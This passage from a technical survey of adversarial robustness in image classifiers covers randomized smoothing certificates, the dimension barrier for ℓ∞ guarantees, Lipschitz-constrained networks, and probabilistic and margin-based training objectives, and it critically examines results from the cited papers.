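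The vote changes slowly by construction. Perturbing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and when δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If δ is half as long as σ, the two distributions overlap by 80%, whether the input has three values or 150,528. No class can gain or lose a larger share of the vote than the part that does not overlap. As Brau and colleagues state the result, Φ⁻¹ of a class's share of the vote changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for every base classifier. The guarantee still involves a maximum over perturbations, but the theorem bounds it for all models at once, so nobody has to search for the worst perturbation to each image.

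The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, typical noise on an ImageNet photograph has an ℓ2 norm of 194, while the certified radii at that noise level are all below 2. A network trained only on clean photographs would do badly on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with added noise at the same σ.

### Certification by sampling

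For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence limit p for p_A that exceeds the true value with probability at most 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

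The last step assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single runner-up. This weakens the guarantee only slightly, because in practice one class usually gets most of them.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class, p is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ for an exact share of 99%. Sampling reduces the radius much more when the vote is unanimous. If all N copies agree, the confidence limit is the value of p for which unanimity would have probability 0.001, so p = 0.001^(1/N), which caps the radius.

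| Noisy copies, all in one class | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

The ceiling applies even if f returns the same class for every input, so that the true radius is infinite. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take 24 million copies. A stricter failure probability lowers the ceiling only slightly. With 100,000 copies, going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million lowers it from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of copies would restore it.

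### ImageNet results and the choice of σ

Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the base classifier and ran the certification procedure on 500 ImageNet test images. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-resolution ImageNet. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the procedure classified correctly and certified to at least the stated radius.

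| σ | Unchanged images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1.0 can change a single pixel value by the full brightness range, or 1,000 of them by 8 levels out of 255 each. The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.50. (The paper's summary table credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50, which this ceiling rules out.)

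The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise hides more of the image. Going from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.00 lowers accuracy on unchanged images by 23 percentage points, and each σ in the table is the best choice for some radius. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that varying σ with the input, for example to use more noise on images that can tolerate it, can never give a larger radius for the same p_A and σ, and that the radius then depends heavily on the dimension. This is because Gaussians with different σ become very easy to tell apart in high dimensions, so the vote can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

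Too much noise can also remove a class entirely from the smoothed classifier's predictions. The classifier in the earlier example is right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, 99% of noisy copies are still right and the certified radius is 0.23. The vote actually flips at a distance of about 1.4, so smoothing has removed most of this classifier's robustness. Once σ exceeds about 0.103, most noisy copies land outside the correct region and the vote is wrong at the image itself. In the constructed examples of *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the certified radius likewise rises with σ to a peak and then falls, and the peak is lower in higher dimensions.

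Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. At that rate, 50,000 images would take about two months, which explains the sample of 500. Prediction without certification needs far fewer noisy copies. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of images classified correctly from 65% to 69% and reduced abstentions from 12% to 1%, but it also increased the time per prediction from 0.15 seconds to 15 seconds.

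An attacker can also exploit the classifier's option to abstain. Inside the certified radius, an attacker cannot make another class win, but may be able to bring the vote close to a tie. A classifier that draws a limited number of copies will then often abstain, leaving the user without an answer. The theorem still holds because it concerns the exact vote.

### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞ attacks

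The certificate covers a Euclidean ball, while most of the attacks in earlier sections use an ℓ∞ ball. With d input values, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie ε√d from the centre, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. On ImageNet, R = 1 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66/255, a sixth of the standard radius. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires R = 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracy at R = 1.5 was 14%. The most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 75% accuracy under attack at 8/255, but this accuracy is not proven.

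Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms, and this is true for the ℓ1 norm. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise in a cube to certify 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. Three papers from 2020 proved that no such improvement is possible for the ℓ∞ norm in high dimensions.

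Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the simplest argument in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. Suppose f adds up its d input values and chooses the class by whether the sum exceeds a threshold. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by εd. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value changes the sum by only about σ√d, because most of it cancels. An ε of a few times σ/√d is therefore enough to change the majority class, whatever the noise distribution. When 99% of noisy copies get one class and 1% another, the largest ℓ∞ radius that any independent noise can certify is 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise already certifies 2.3σ/√d.

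In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allow the noise to be correlated across pixels. To protect every possible base classifier, the noise must have a distribution that stays almost unchanged when shifted by any allowed perturbation. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains at least d/2 perpendicular perturbations of length ε√d, and the noise must be wide in all of those directions. They conclude that for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels, until the noise obscures the image. Dividing the Euclidean radius by √d therefore gives close to the best ℓ∞ guarantee that smoothing can provide.

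Yang and colleagues prove the most general version, which also covers noise that depends on the input. If a certificate uses only the class probabilities, the useful ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. They assume that smoothing keeps inputs distinguishable if they are at least 1 apart in the chosen norm. This assumption, which they call very mild, can apply in the ℓ∞ norm to two photographs that differ in a single pixel, and a classifier rarely needs to tell those apart.

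The distinction matters because large images repeat a lot of information. Cohen and colleagues point out that a 224×224 photograph remains recognizable under much more noise than a 56×56 version, because averaging blocks of 4×4 pixels turns the large version into the small one and divides the noise by four. If extra pixels only repeated the picture, σ could grow in proportion to √d and the certifiable ℓ∞ radius would not shrink. In the results so far, ImageNet photographs tolerate more noise than CIFAR-10 images, but not enough to keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking. At σ = 1.00, accuracy was 44% among ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 47% among CIFAR-10's ten. But an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values, so the Euclidean radius must be seven times as large to cover the same ℓ∞ ball. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 12% at a Euclidean radius of 3.0, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius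 of 2/255, while on CIFAR-10 it was 14% at a radius of 1.5, which corresponds to 7/255.

A certificate can also use information beyond the class probabilities. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that computes many other statistics of the base classifier and certifies larger radii, but takes 100 times as long. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling randomized smoothing as another possible approach, but it also adds computation.

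### Better base classifiers

For Euclidean perturbations, a larger radius at a given σ requires a base classifier that is right more often in noise. Raising p_A from 90% to 99% increases the two-class radius from 1.28σ to 2.33σ.

One way to do this is adversarial training. Hadi Salman and others combined it with smoothing in 2019, according to Blum and colleagues, who used TRADES in the same role. Adding a search for harmful perturbations to noise augmentation should push the vote further from a tie in the directions where it is weakest. Training again requires the computation for that search, but the certificate still doesn't depend on how well the search works.

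Another approach removes noise from the image before passing it to an unmodified classifier. The theorem holds for any function f, so f can be a denoiser followed by an existing classifier that was not trained on noisy images. The certificate then applies to the combination. Salman and others published this method, denoised smoothing, in 2020. Later work used diffusion models as the denoiser, which suit the task well because they are image generators trained to remove Gaussian noise step by step. The drawback is that the denoiser has to process every noisy copy.

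Both approaches raise p_A and leave the formula unchanged, so the ceiling of 3.81σ and the dimension barrier still apply.

### Networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how much a function can amplify a change to its input. If a network's vector of class scores has constant L in the Euclidean norm, no perturbation shorter than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

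can change the prediction. The certificate needs one forward pass and no sampling. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing follows the same logic. The values Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) serve as scores that change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so their difference changes by at most 2/σ, and dividing by that slope gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

Ordinary networks without attention layers also have finite Lipschitz constants, but the computable bounds are usually too large to be useful. At one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, yet the decision boundary was only about 0.07 away. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image. The usual way to build such a network is to keep its weight matrices orthogonal, so that each layer preserves lengths.

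For years, such networks did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion weights. It updates orthogonal matrices directly and replaces convolutions with shifts of the feature maps. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution preserves all lengths only if it shifts the whole image, with a possible change of sign. The table compares its results with those of the smoothed classifiers from 2019.

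| Dataset and method | Unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.14 |
| ImageNet, smoothing, σ = 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 68.6% | 0.28 |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt is clearly ahead, although this version was also trained on images from a diffusion model. A smaller version trained without those images had 58.8% certified accuracy at the same radius, about the same as smoothing. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, LipNeXt did better than an earlier Lipschitz network, which had 14.2% certified accuracy, but it remains well behind a much smaller smoothed network from seven years earlier. It is probably even further behind the best current smoothed classifiers, since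 Hu and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion denoisers have improved smoothing.

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is nevertheless unsuitable where security is critical, because up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false and each one takes thousands of forward passes or more. The computing time is a serious objection for any system that must certify its answers as it gives them. The false certificates are a weaker objection, because it takes little to reduce their probability to one in a million.

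A deterministic certificate can also fail if the program that computes it is flawed. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the reference code for a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though attacks found many adversarial perturbations within that radius. Power iteration, a common way to compute a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes every certified radius too large. LipNeXt avoids power iteration but trains with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

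## Training for most perturbations instead of all

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over predictions on randomly perturbed copies of an input, so rare errors don't change the result. Other methods keep a single prediction per input and train the model to withstand most perturbations in the ball, giving little or no weight to the rarest failures. Each of these methods has a parameter that moves the objective from the average over perturbations to the maximum. When inputs have thousands of dimensions, most settings of this parameter give an objective much closer to the average than the setting suggests.

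### The q-norm of the loss

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, raise the loss to a power q before averaging it over random perturbations, then take the q-th root:

‖L‖_q = ( E over δ [ L(θ, x+δ, y)^q ] )^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the mean loss. As q grows, the largest losses dominate the average, and the result approaches the maximum loss.

Suppose that the loss is 10 on one millionth of the ball and 0 everywhere else. The q-norm is then 10 · (10⁻⁶)^(1/q).

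| q | q-norm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

In general, a region that fills a share μ of the ball counts for μ^(1/q) of its loss. At q = 100, a region that fills one millionth of the ball counts for about 87% of its loss, close to the worst case, but the relevant regions for image classifiers are usually much smaller. For example, a CIFAR-10 image might lie at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from a flat decision boundary, with perturbations limited to ±0.03 per coordinate. An attacker may well reach that boundary, but by Ford and colleagues' half-space relation, a uniformly random perturbation crosses it with a probability below 10⁻¹⁸⁰. The region beyond the boundary then counts for less than 2% of its loss at q = 100, and for about two thirds at q = 1,000.

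### Path sampling

The simplest estimator of the q-norm, which averages L^q over m random perturbations and takes the qth root, fails for large q. Its estimate always lies between m^(−1/q) times the largest loss in the sample and that loss itself. With 500 draws and q = 1,000, the factor is 0.994, so the estimate almost equals the largest loss among the 500 draws. In the example above, 500 draws miss the bad region 99.95% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.

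Rice and colleagues borrow a method from physics called path sampling. Let z(t) be the mean of L^t, so that z(0) = 1 and the q-norm is z(q)^(1/q). Differentiating the logarithm gives

d/dt log z(t) = E[ L^t log L ] / E[ L^t ]

The right-hand side is the mean of log L when perturbations are drawn with a probability proportional to L^t. Integrating from 0 to q and dividing by q shows that the logarithm of the q-norm is the average of these means over all t between 0 and q. The procedure follows directly:

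1. Choose m values of t, evenly spaced from 0 to q.
2. For each t, draw one perturbation with density proportional to L^t, starting from the previous one.
3. Take the geometric mean of the m losses.

The first draws are ordinary random noise, and later ones concentrate in regions of high loss. As a check, suppose the loss outside the bad region is 0.01 (an exact zero would make the geometric mean zero). The bad region outweighs the rest of the ball once 10⁻⁶ · (10/0.01)^t exceeds 1, which happens at t = 2. For q = 100, about 2% of the draws therefore have a loss of 0.01 and 98% have a loss of 10. Their geometric mean is 0.01^0.02 × 10^0.98 = 8.7, which matches the table.

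This works only if the samples reach the high-loss region. Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the perturbation as a particle with random momentum. The gradient of the loss pushes the particle toward higher losses, and the particle bounces off the boundary of the ball. The procedure is fairly similar to noisy PGD, so gradient masking could make it fail in the same way.

The table shows their path-sampling estimates for three CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ radius 0.03, next to the loss that PGD found.

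| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The network trained on random perturbations is better than the adversarially trained one up to q = 10 and worse from q = 100 on. Plain sampling underestimates this reversal, giving both networks a score of 0.76 at q = 1,000.

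Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's estimate is little more than a quarter of the loss under PGD. The high dimension of the perturbation space is a likely reason, although the sampler may also have missed some of the worst regions. Another test used flips, small rotations, rescalings and crops, which take only a few numbers to describe. In that test, the estimate at q = 1,000 was 4.9 and the largest loss found was 5.6.

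Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks to minimize the q-norm. At q = 1,000, training with path sampling gave a loss of 1.65 under PGD, compared with 3.49 for plain sampling with the same number of iterations. Adversarial training gave 0.27. On CIFAR-10, a decent estimate of the q-norm took too many samples per update, and they leave open how best to train with it.

### Ignoring a fraction ρ of the ball

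Requiring a model to withstand 99% of random perturbations does not determine which q to use. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes the tolerated fraction of failures, ρ, in the training objective. For each input, u is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the ball, and training minimizes the mean of u over the data. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an input counts as a failure only when more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations cause errors.

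This u is hard to minimize directly, so Robey and colleagues replace it with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, and it equals

min over α of α + (1/ρ) E over δ [ max(0, L(θ, x+δ, y) − α) ]

The best threshold α is u itself, and CVaR is never smaller than u. However, CVaR averages over the worst perturbations, which the original objective ignores. In the running example with ρ = 0.01, u is 0 and CVaR is 0.001, so the bad region adds only a ten-thousandth of its loss to the new objective.

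The training algorithm needs no gradient with respect to the input. For each batch it does the following:

1. Draw M random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. Move each image's α up if more than a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it, and down otherwise. Repeat with new perturbations.
3. Update the weights using only the perturbations whose loss exceeds α.

Finding α is a convex problem for any network, so it has none of the local maxima where PGD can get stuck. The difficulty is that the implementation samples 20 perturbations per image, which gives only an 18% chance of including one from the worst 1%.

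### Why the trade-off disappears

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Robey and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, allowing failures on any fixed positive fraction ρ of perturbations removes nearly all of this drop in high dimensions. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, and the perturbations fill a Euclidean ball of radius ε. When no failures are allowed, the best robust linear classifier behaves as if each centre were closer to the origin by ε. Allowing a fraction ρ reduces this shift to v, the distance from the centre of the ball to a cap containing a fraction ρ of its volume. The accuracy gap between this classifier and the best ordinary one then falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, whereas with ρ = 0 the gap does not fall as d grows.

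The trade-off disappears because v is small in high dimensions, at about εΦ⁻¹(1−ρ)/√d. For the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a linear classifier needs a margin of only 4% of the ball's radius ε to withstand 99% of perturbations from the ball, and 9% of ε to withstand all but one in a million.

In another theorem, Robey and colleagues construct, for any small fraction ρ₀, a family of classifiers for which adversarially robust learning needs a number of training examples that grows with log(1/ρ₀). Learning with a tolerance of at least ρ₀ needs only a fixed number, the same as ordinary learning. The theorem proves that such families exist, but it doesn't establish whether image classifiers are among them.

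### Results in noise and under attack

Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The "99% robust" column gives the share of test images that the model labels correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Unchanged images | Random perturbations | 99% robust | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random perturbations | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
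| PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| DALE (adversarial) | 84.8% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

CVaR training loses less than a point of accuracy on unchanged images and beats every competing method on its own measure. Its lead over DALE is 5.7 points, slightly less than the "more than six" in the paper's text. But the trained model has no useful robustness to PGD, which finds an error on 99.3% of the images, even though the model withstands at least 99% of random perturbations in the same ball on 88.6% of them.

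On MNIST, CVaR training reached 26.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with almost zero for ordinary training and 94.5% for adversarial training. Lowering ρ raised accuracy under attack but reduced accuracy on unchanged images, so ρ does adjust the tradeoff in the intended direction.

### PRBench and the choice of denominator

Zhang and colleagues built *PRBench* to compare training methods for random and adversarial perturbations under the same conditions. It covers 229 models across ten architectures and seven datasets. For each model, it records training time, accuracy on unchanged images, accuracy under three attacks (PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack), and results for 100 random perturbations per image. It also measures how much robustness drops from training images to test images.

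They mainly conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random perturbations as a side effect, while training on random perturbations does almost nothing against attacks. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at random perturbations.

Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and those of Robey and colleagues comes from the denominator. Robey and colleagues divide by all test images, while Zhang and colleagues divide by only the images that the model classifies correctly without noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that is consistently wrong is not robust, but Robey and colleagues' published formula already counts a consistently wrong answer as a failure. The new denominator removes the penalty for classifying fewer images correctly without noise.

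Multiplying the new figure by the accuracy on unchanged images gives approximately the old figure. The table shows this calculation for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with noise of up to ±0.03.

| Training | Unchanged images | 99% robust, of correct images | 99% robust, of all images | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3 |
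| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 44.8% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 44.0% | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues introduce KL-PGD, a variant that searches for the perturbation with the largest KL divergence, as TRADES does, and then trains on it with the ordinary loss. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors.

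All the adversarial methods are ahead when only correctly classified images are counted, but across all images, training with uniform noise does best in the table and even ordinary training beats PGD. Stronger noise favours adversarial training. At ±0.12, the PGD-trained model is correct both with and without noise in about 80% of cases, against 66% for uniform-noise training. Training with Gaussian noise also reaches about 80%. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the same calculation at ±0.12 gives 70% for ordinary training and 59% for PGD, because adversarial training lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 79.9% to 63.3%. Training that improves robustness to random noise can therefore increase the total number of errors.

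The benchmark's results for CVaR training are less favorable than the original paper's. Robey and colleagues say that CVaR training needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in the benchmark it took twice as long as PGD training. Training on single random perturbations also did better on the measure that CVaR training was designed for. The CVaR model showed signs of gradient masking as well. Its accuracy was 41.8% under ten-step PGD and 33.5% under 20-step PGD, but 0.0% under Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack.

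Methods that train on random perturbations have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than adversarial training does. With noise of ±0.03, the share of perturbations classified correctly was 11.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the PGD-trained model, 4.8 points lower for the model trained on uniform noise and 3.9 points lower for the CVaR model. Zhang and colleagues support this with bounds on the generalization gap. The bound for adversarial training has an extra term because taking the maximum over perturbations makes the loss less smooth.

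### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

A more recent method tries to improve robustness to random perturbations by way of an attack. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower bound on the probability that a randomly perturbed input keeps its correct label. They write the bound with a KL divergence between two distributions, one concentrated near the image and one that favours inputs with a high loss. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

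P(correct) ≥ 1 − E over δ [ L(x+δ) ] / L_min

where L_min is the smallest loss that a misclassified input can have. This is Markov's inequality. A misclassified input gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so L_min is at least ln 2, or 0.69. Maximizing the bound means minimizing the average loss under Gaussian noise, which is ordinary noise augmentation.

The algorithm does something else. It draws perturbations with a density proportional to the Gaussian times exp(c₂L), with c₂ = 0.42, so that harmful perturbations are more likely. It then gives each one a weight proportional to exp(−βL). Setting β = c₂ would cancel the preference for harmful perturbations and bring back the noise average. But the algorithm draws only one perturbation per image, and weights that steep would almost remove the hardest images from the batch. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir therefore set β to 0.001.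 They prove that, with exact sampling and large batches, each update then follows the gradient of

(1/λ) log E over δ [ exp(λL) ], with λ = c₂ − β = 0.419

on a slightly reweighted dataset. This is one more dial between the mean (λ near 0) and the maximum (λ very large). In the running example it gives about 0.00016, far closer to the mean of 0.00001 than to the maximum of 10.

The table compares the method with PGD training. The noise column uses a perturbation scale of 0.2, far larger than the attack radius of 8/255.

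| Dataset and network | Training | Unchanged images | Noise | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.0% | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Probabilistic | 82.4% | 80.6% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.6% | 59.0% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | Probabilistic | 50.0% | 67.1% | 17.3% |

At a noise scale of 0.1, the lead over PGD training is only 0.2 to 0.3 points on these two networks. The method also takes 100 gradient steps to produce each perturbation, while PGD training takes ten.

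Training on noise gives almost no accuracy under PGD, so an objective this close to the noise average should not reach 32.5%. The sampler probably explains the difference. The theory assumes that the perturbations come from Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step. With a step size of 0.3, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 0.77, but the listed value is 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is essentially a gradient attack with a distance penalty, which makes the method a form of adversarial training.

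The weights are also unlikely to matter much. With β = 0.001, a perturbation with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of one with a loss of 0. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir nevertheless report that accuracy in noise fell from 67.1% to 64.0% on the CIFAR-100 network above when they removed the weights, and they attribute the drop to the removal. Removing the weights made no difference on a ResNet-18. Random variation between training runs seems a more likely cause of the drop, but the tables don't include repeated runs to check this.

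### Accidents and attackers

Tolerating rare failures is easiest to justify when no adversary chooses the perturbation. Engineers who design control systems often require a constraint to hold with high probability, because a design that handles every conceivable disturbance can perform badly under ordinary ones. Robey and colleagues apply the same reasoning to classifiers. Rice and colleagues add that the worst case is not meaningful for Gaussian noise, because the noise can be arbitrarily large.

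The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the system runs. If a camera classifies 30 images per second, with independent noise in each, a 1% failure rate would produce an error about every three seconds, and a rate of one in a million would produce one about every nine hours. The 1% tolerance in these experiments is too generous for many uses, and 100 random perturbations per image are too few to verify a much stricter one.

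An attacker looks for the fraction of perturbations on which the objective allows errors. If 1% of perturbations cause errors, an attacker with no access to gradients has a 95% chance of finding one by trying 300 at random. Reducing the fraction to one in a billion makes random search impractical, but it doesn't necessarily slow down an attacker who can follow gradients.

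## Averages over the data: typical inputs and the weakest ones

Fisher penalties, gradient penalties and adversarial training all minimize a mean over training inputs. That mean can fall while some inputs become easier to attack. Similarly, an objective that ignores a fraction of the perturbations around one input can miss a harmful one.

### Ten margins

Suppose a model classifies ten inputs correctly and further training changes their margins. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point that the model classifies differently.

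| | Margins of the ten inputs | Mean | Minimum | Robust at ε = 0.25 | Robust at ε = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| After | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The mean margin rose by 30%, while the smallest margin shrank to a sixth of its earlier value. The training made the model less robust to attacks of length 0.25 but more robust to attacks of length 0.55.

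If misclassified inputs count as zero, the mean margin equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. It therefore includes robustness at radii that the threat model doesn't allow. Capping each margin at τ removes this contribution. With a cap of 0.6, the mean in the example falls from 0.500 to 0.485, so the capped mean ranks the first version higher.

When margins are capped at τ, their mean also limits how many inputs can be weak. If the capped margins have mean m, at most a share (τ−m)/(τ−t) of the inputs can have a margin of t or less. For τ = 0.6 and m = 0.57, at most 10% of inputs have a margin of 0.3 or less. Without a cap, the mean gives no such limit, because a few very large margins can offset any number of small ones.

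### Ordinary training and the closest inputs

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) reports the reverse of this example in ordinary training, where the minimum margin rose and the average margin fell. Each input's signed margin is its distance to the decision boundary, counted as negative if the model misclassifies the input. The minimum margin is the smallest signed margin in the dataset. The average margin is the mean of the unsigned distances, so an input deep inside the wrong region raises it.

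The rising minimum margin has its theoretical basis in a theorem by Daniel Soudry and others. The theorem applies to two-class datasets that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, and to losses, such as the logistic loss, that decay exponentially as the margin of a correct answer grows. For almost all such datasets, gradient descent with a small constant step turns the weight vector toward that of the hard-margin support vector machine, the linear classifier with the largest possible minimum margin. The theorem does not cover the average margin.

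A small example shows why the average can fall. Nine inputs of one class lie at (3, 0) and a tenth lies at (0.2, 1), with the other class as their mirror image through the origin. A vertical boundary through the origin gives the nine inputs a margin of 3 and the tenth a margin of 0.2, for a mean of 2.72. The support vector machine tilts the boundary until all ten margins equal 1.01, moving it much closer to nine inputs to protect one. Robust accuracy rises from 90% to 100% at radius 0.5 but falls from 90% to zero at radius 1.5.

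Wu and Yu trained logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a dataset that satisfies the theorem's conditions. The minimum margin rose toward that of the support vector machine, but the average margin on both training and test images dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling even after the training error reached zero. Three kinds of model on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern, although Wu and Yu could only estimate the margins for those models. They don't claim that the minimum and average margins must conflict, and they point out that the two don't conflict on highly symmetric datasets.

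They conclude that the average margin is the better indicator of robustness. This is reasonable for robust accuracy, which is itself an average over inputs and is hardly affected by a single outlier. The minimum margin matters more for a system in which one failure is unacceptable.

### Rewarding a larger average margin

Wu and Yu's remedy is to subtract a reward for distance from the ordinary loss L, which gives the objective

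mean over inputs of [ L − λ · 1(correct) · min(τ, d) ]

where d is the distance to the boundary and 1(correct) is 1 for correctly classified inputs and 0 for the rest. The cap τ keeps outliers from dominating. For two-class linear models, they prove that the objective remains Fisher consistent, which means that with unlimited data its minimum still gives the most accurate possible classifier.

Computing d for a deep network is intractable, so the method measures distance in the last hidden layer. If the earlier layers never stretch distances, the margin in that layer is a lower bound on the margin in the input. A penalty pushes the weight matrices toward orthogonality to keep the stretch factor close to 1, but it doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, so the method provides no certificate.

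The table shows their MNIST results under PGD with 1,000 steps, for attacks of ℓ2 length 1 and 2. "Orthogonality only" leaves out the reward for distance.

| Network | Training | Unchanged images | Length 1 | Length 2 | Estimated average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 98.2% | 49.2% | 5.1% | 0.80 |
| Fully connected | Orthogonality only | 96.0% | 80.6% | 34.1% | 1.36 |
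| Fully connected | With margin reward | 96.0% | 81.0% | 38.4% | 1.41 |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 99.1% | 90.5% | 87.5% | 1.01 |
| Convolutional | Orthogonality only | 99.3% | 87.8% | 27.0% | 1.34 |
| Convolutional | With margin reward | 99.3% | 97.6% | 97.3% | 1.40 |

In the fully connected network, most of the improvement comes from the orthogonality penalty.

The convolutional results are hard to believe, probably because PGD failed on the network in the table. If 97.3% of images had a margin above 2, the average margin would be at least 1.95, well above the estimated 1.40. The estimate is meant to err on the low side, which could account for some of the difference. But accuracy that barely falls as the radius grows is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list, and the accuracy of a different convolutional network with ordinary training dropped to 22.6% at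 length 2 in the same paper.

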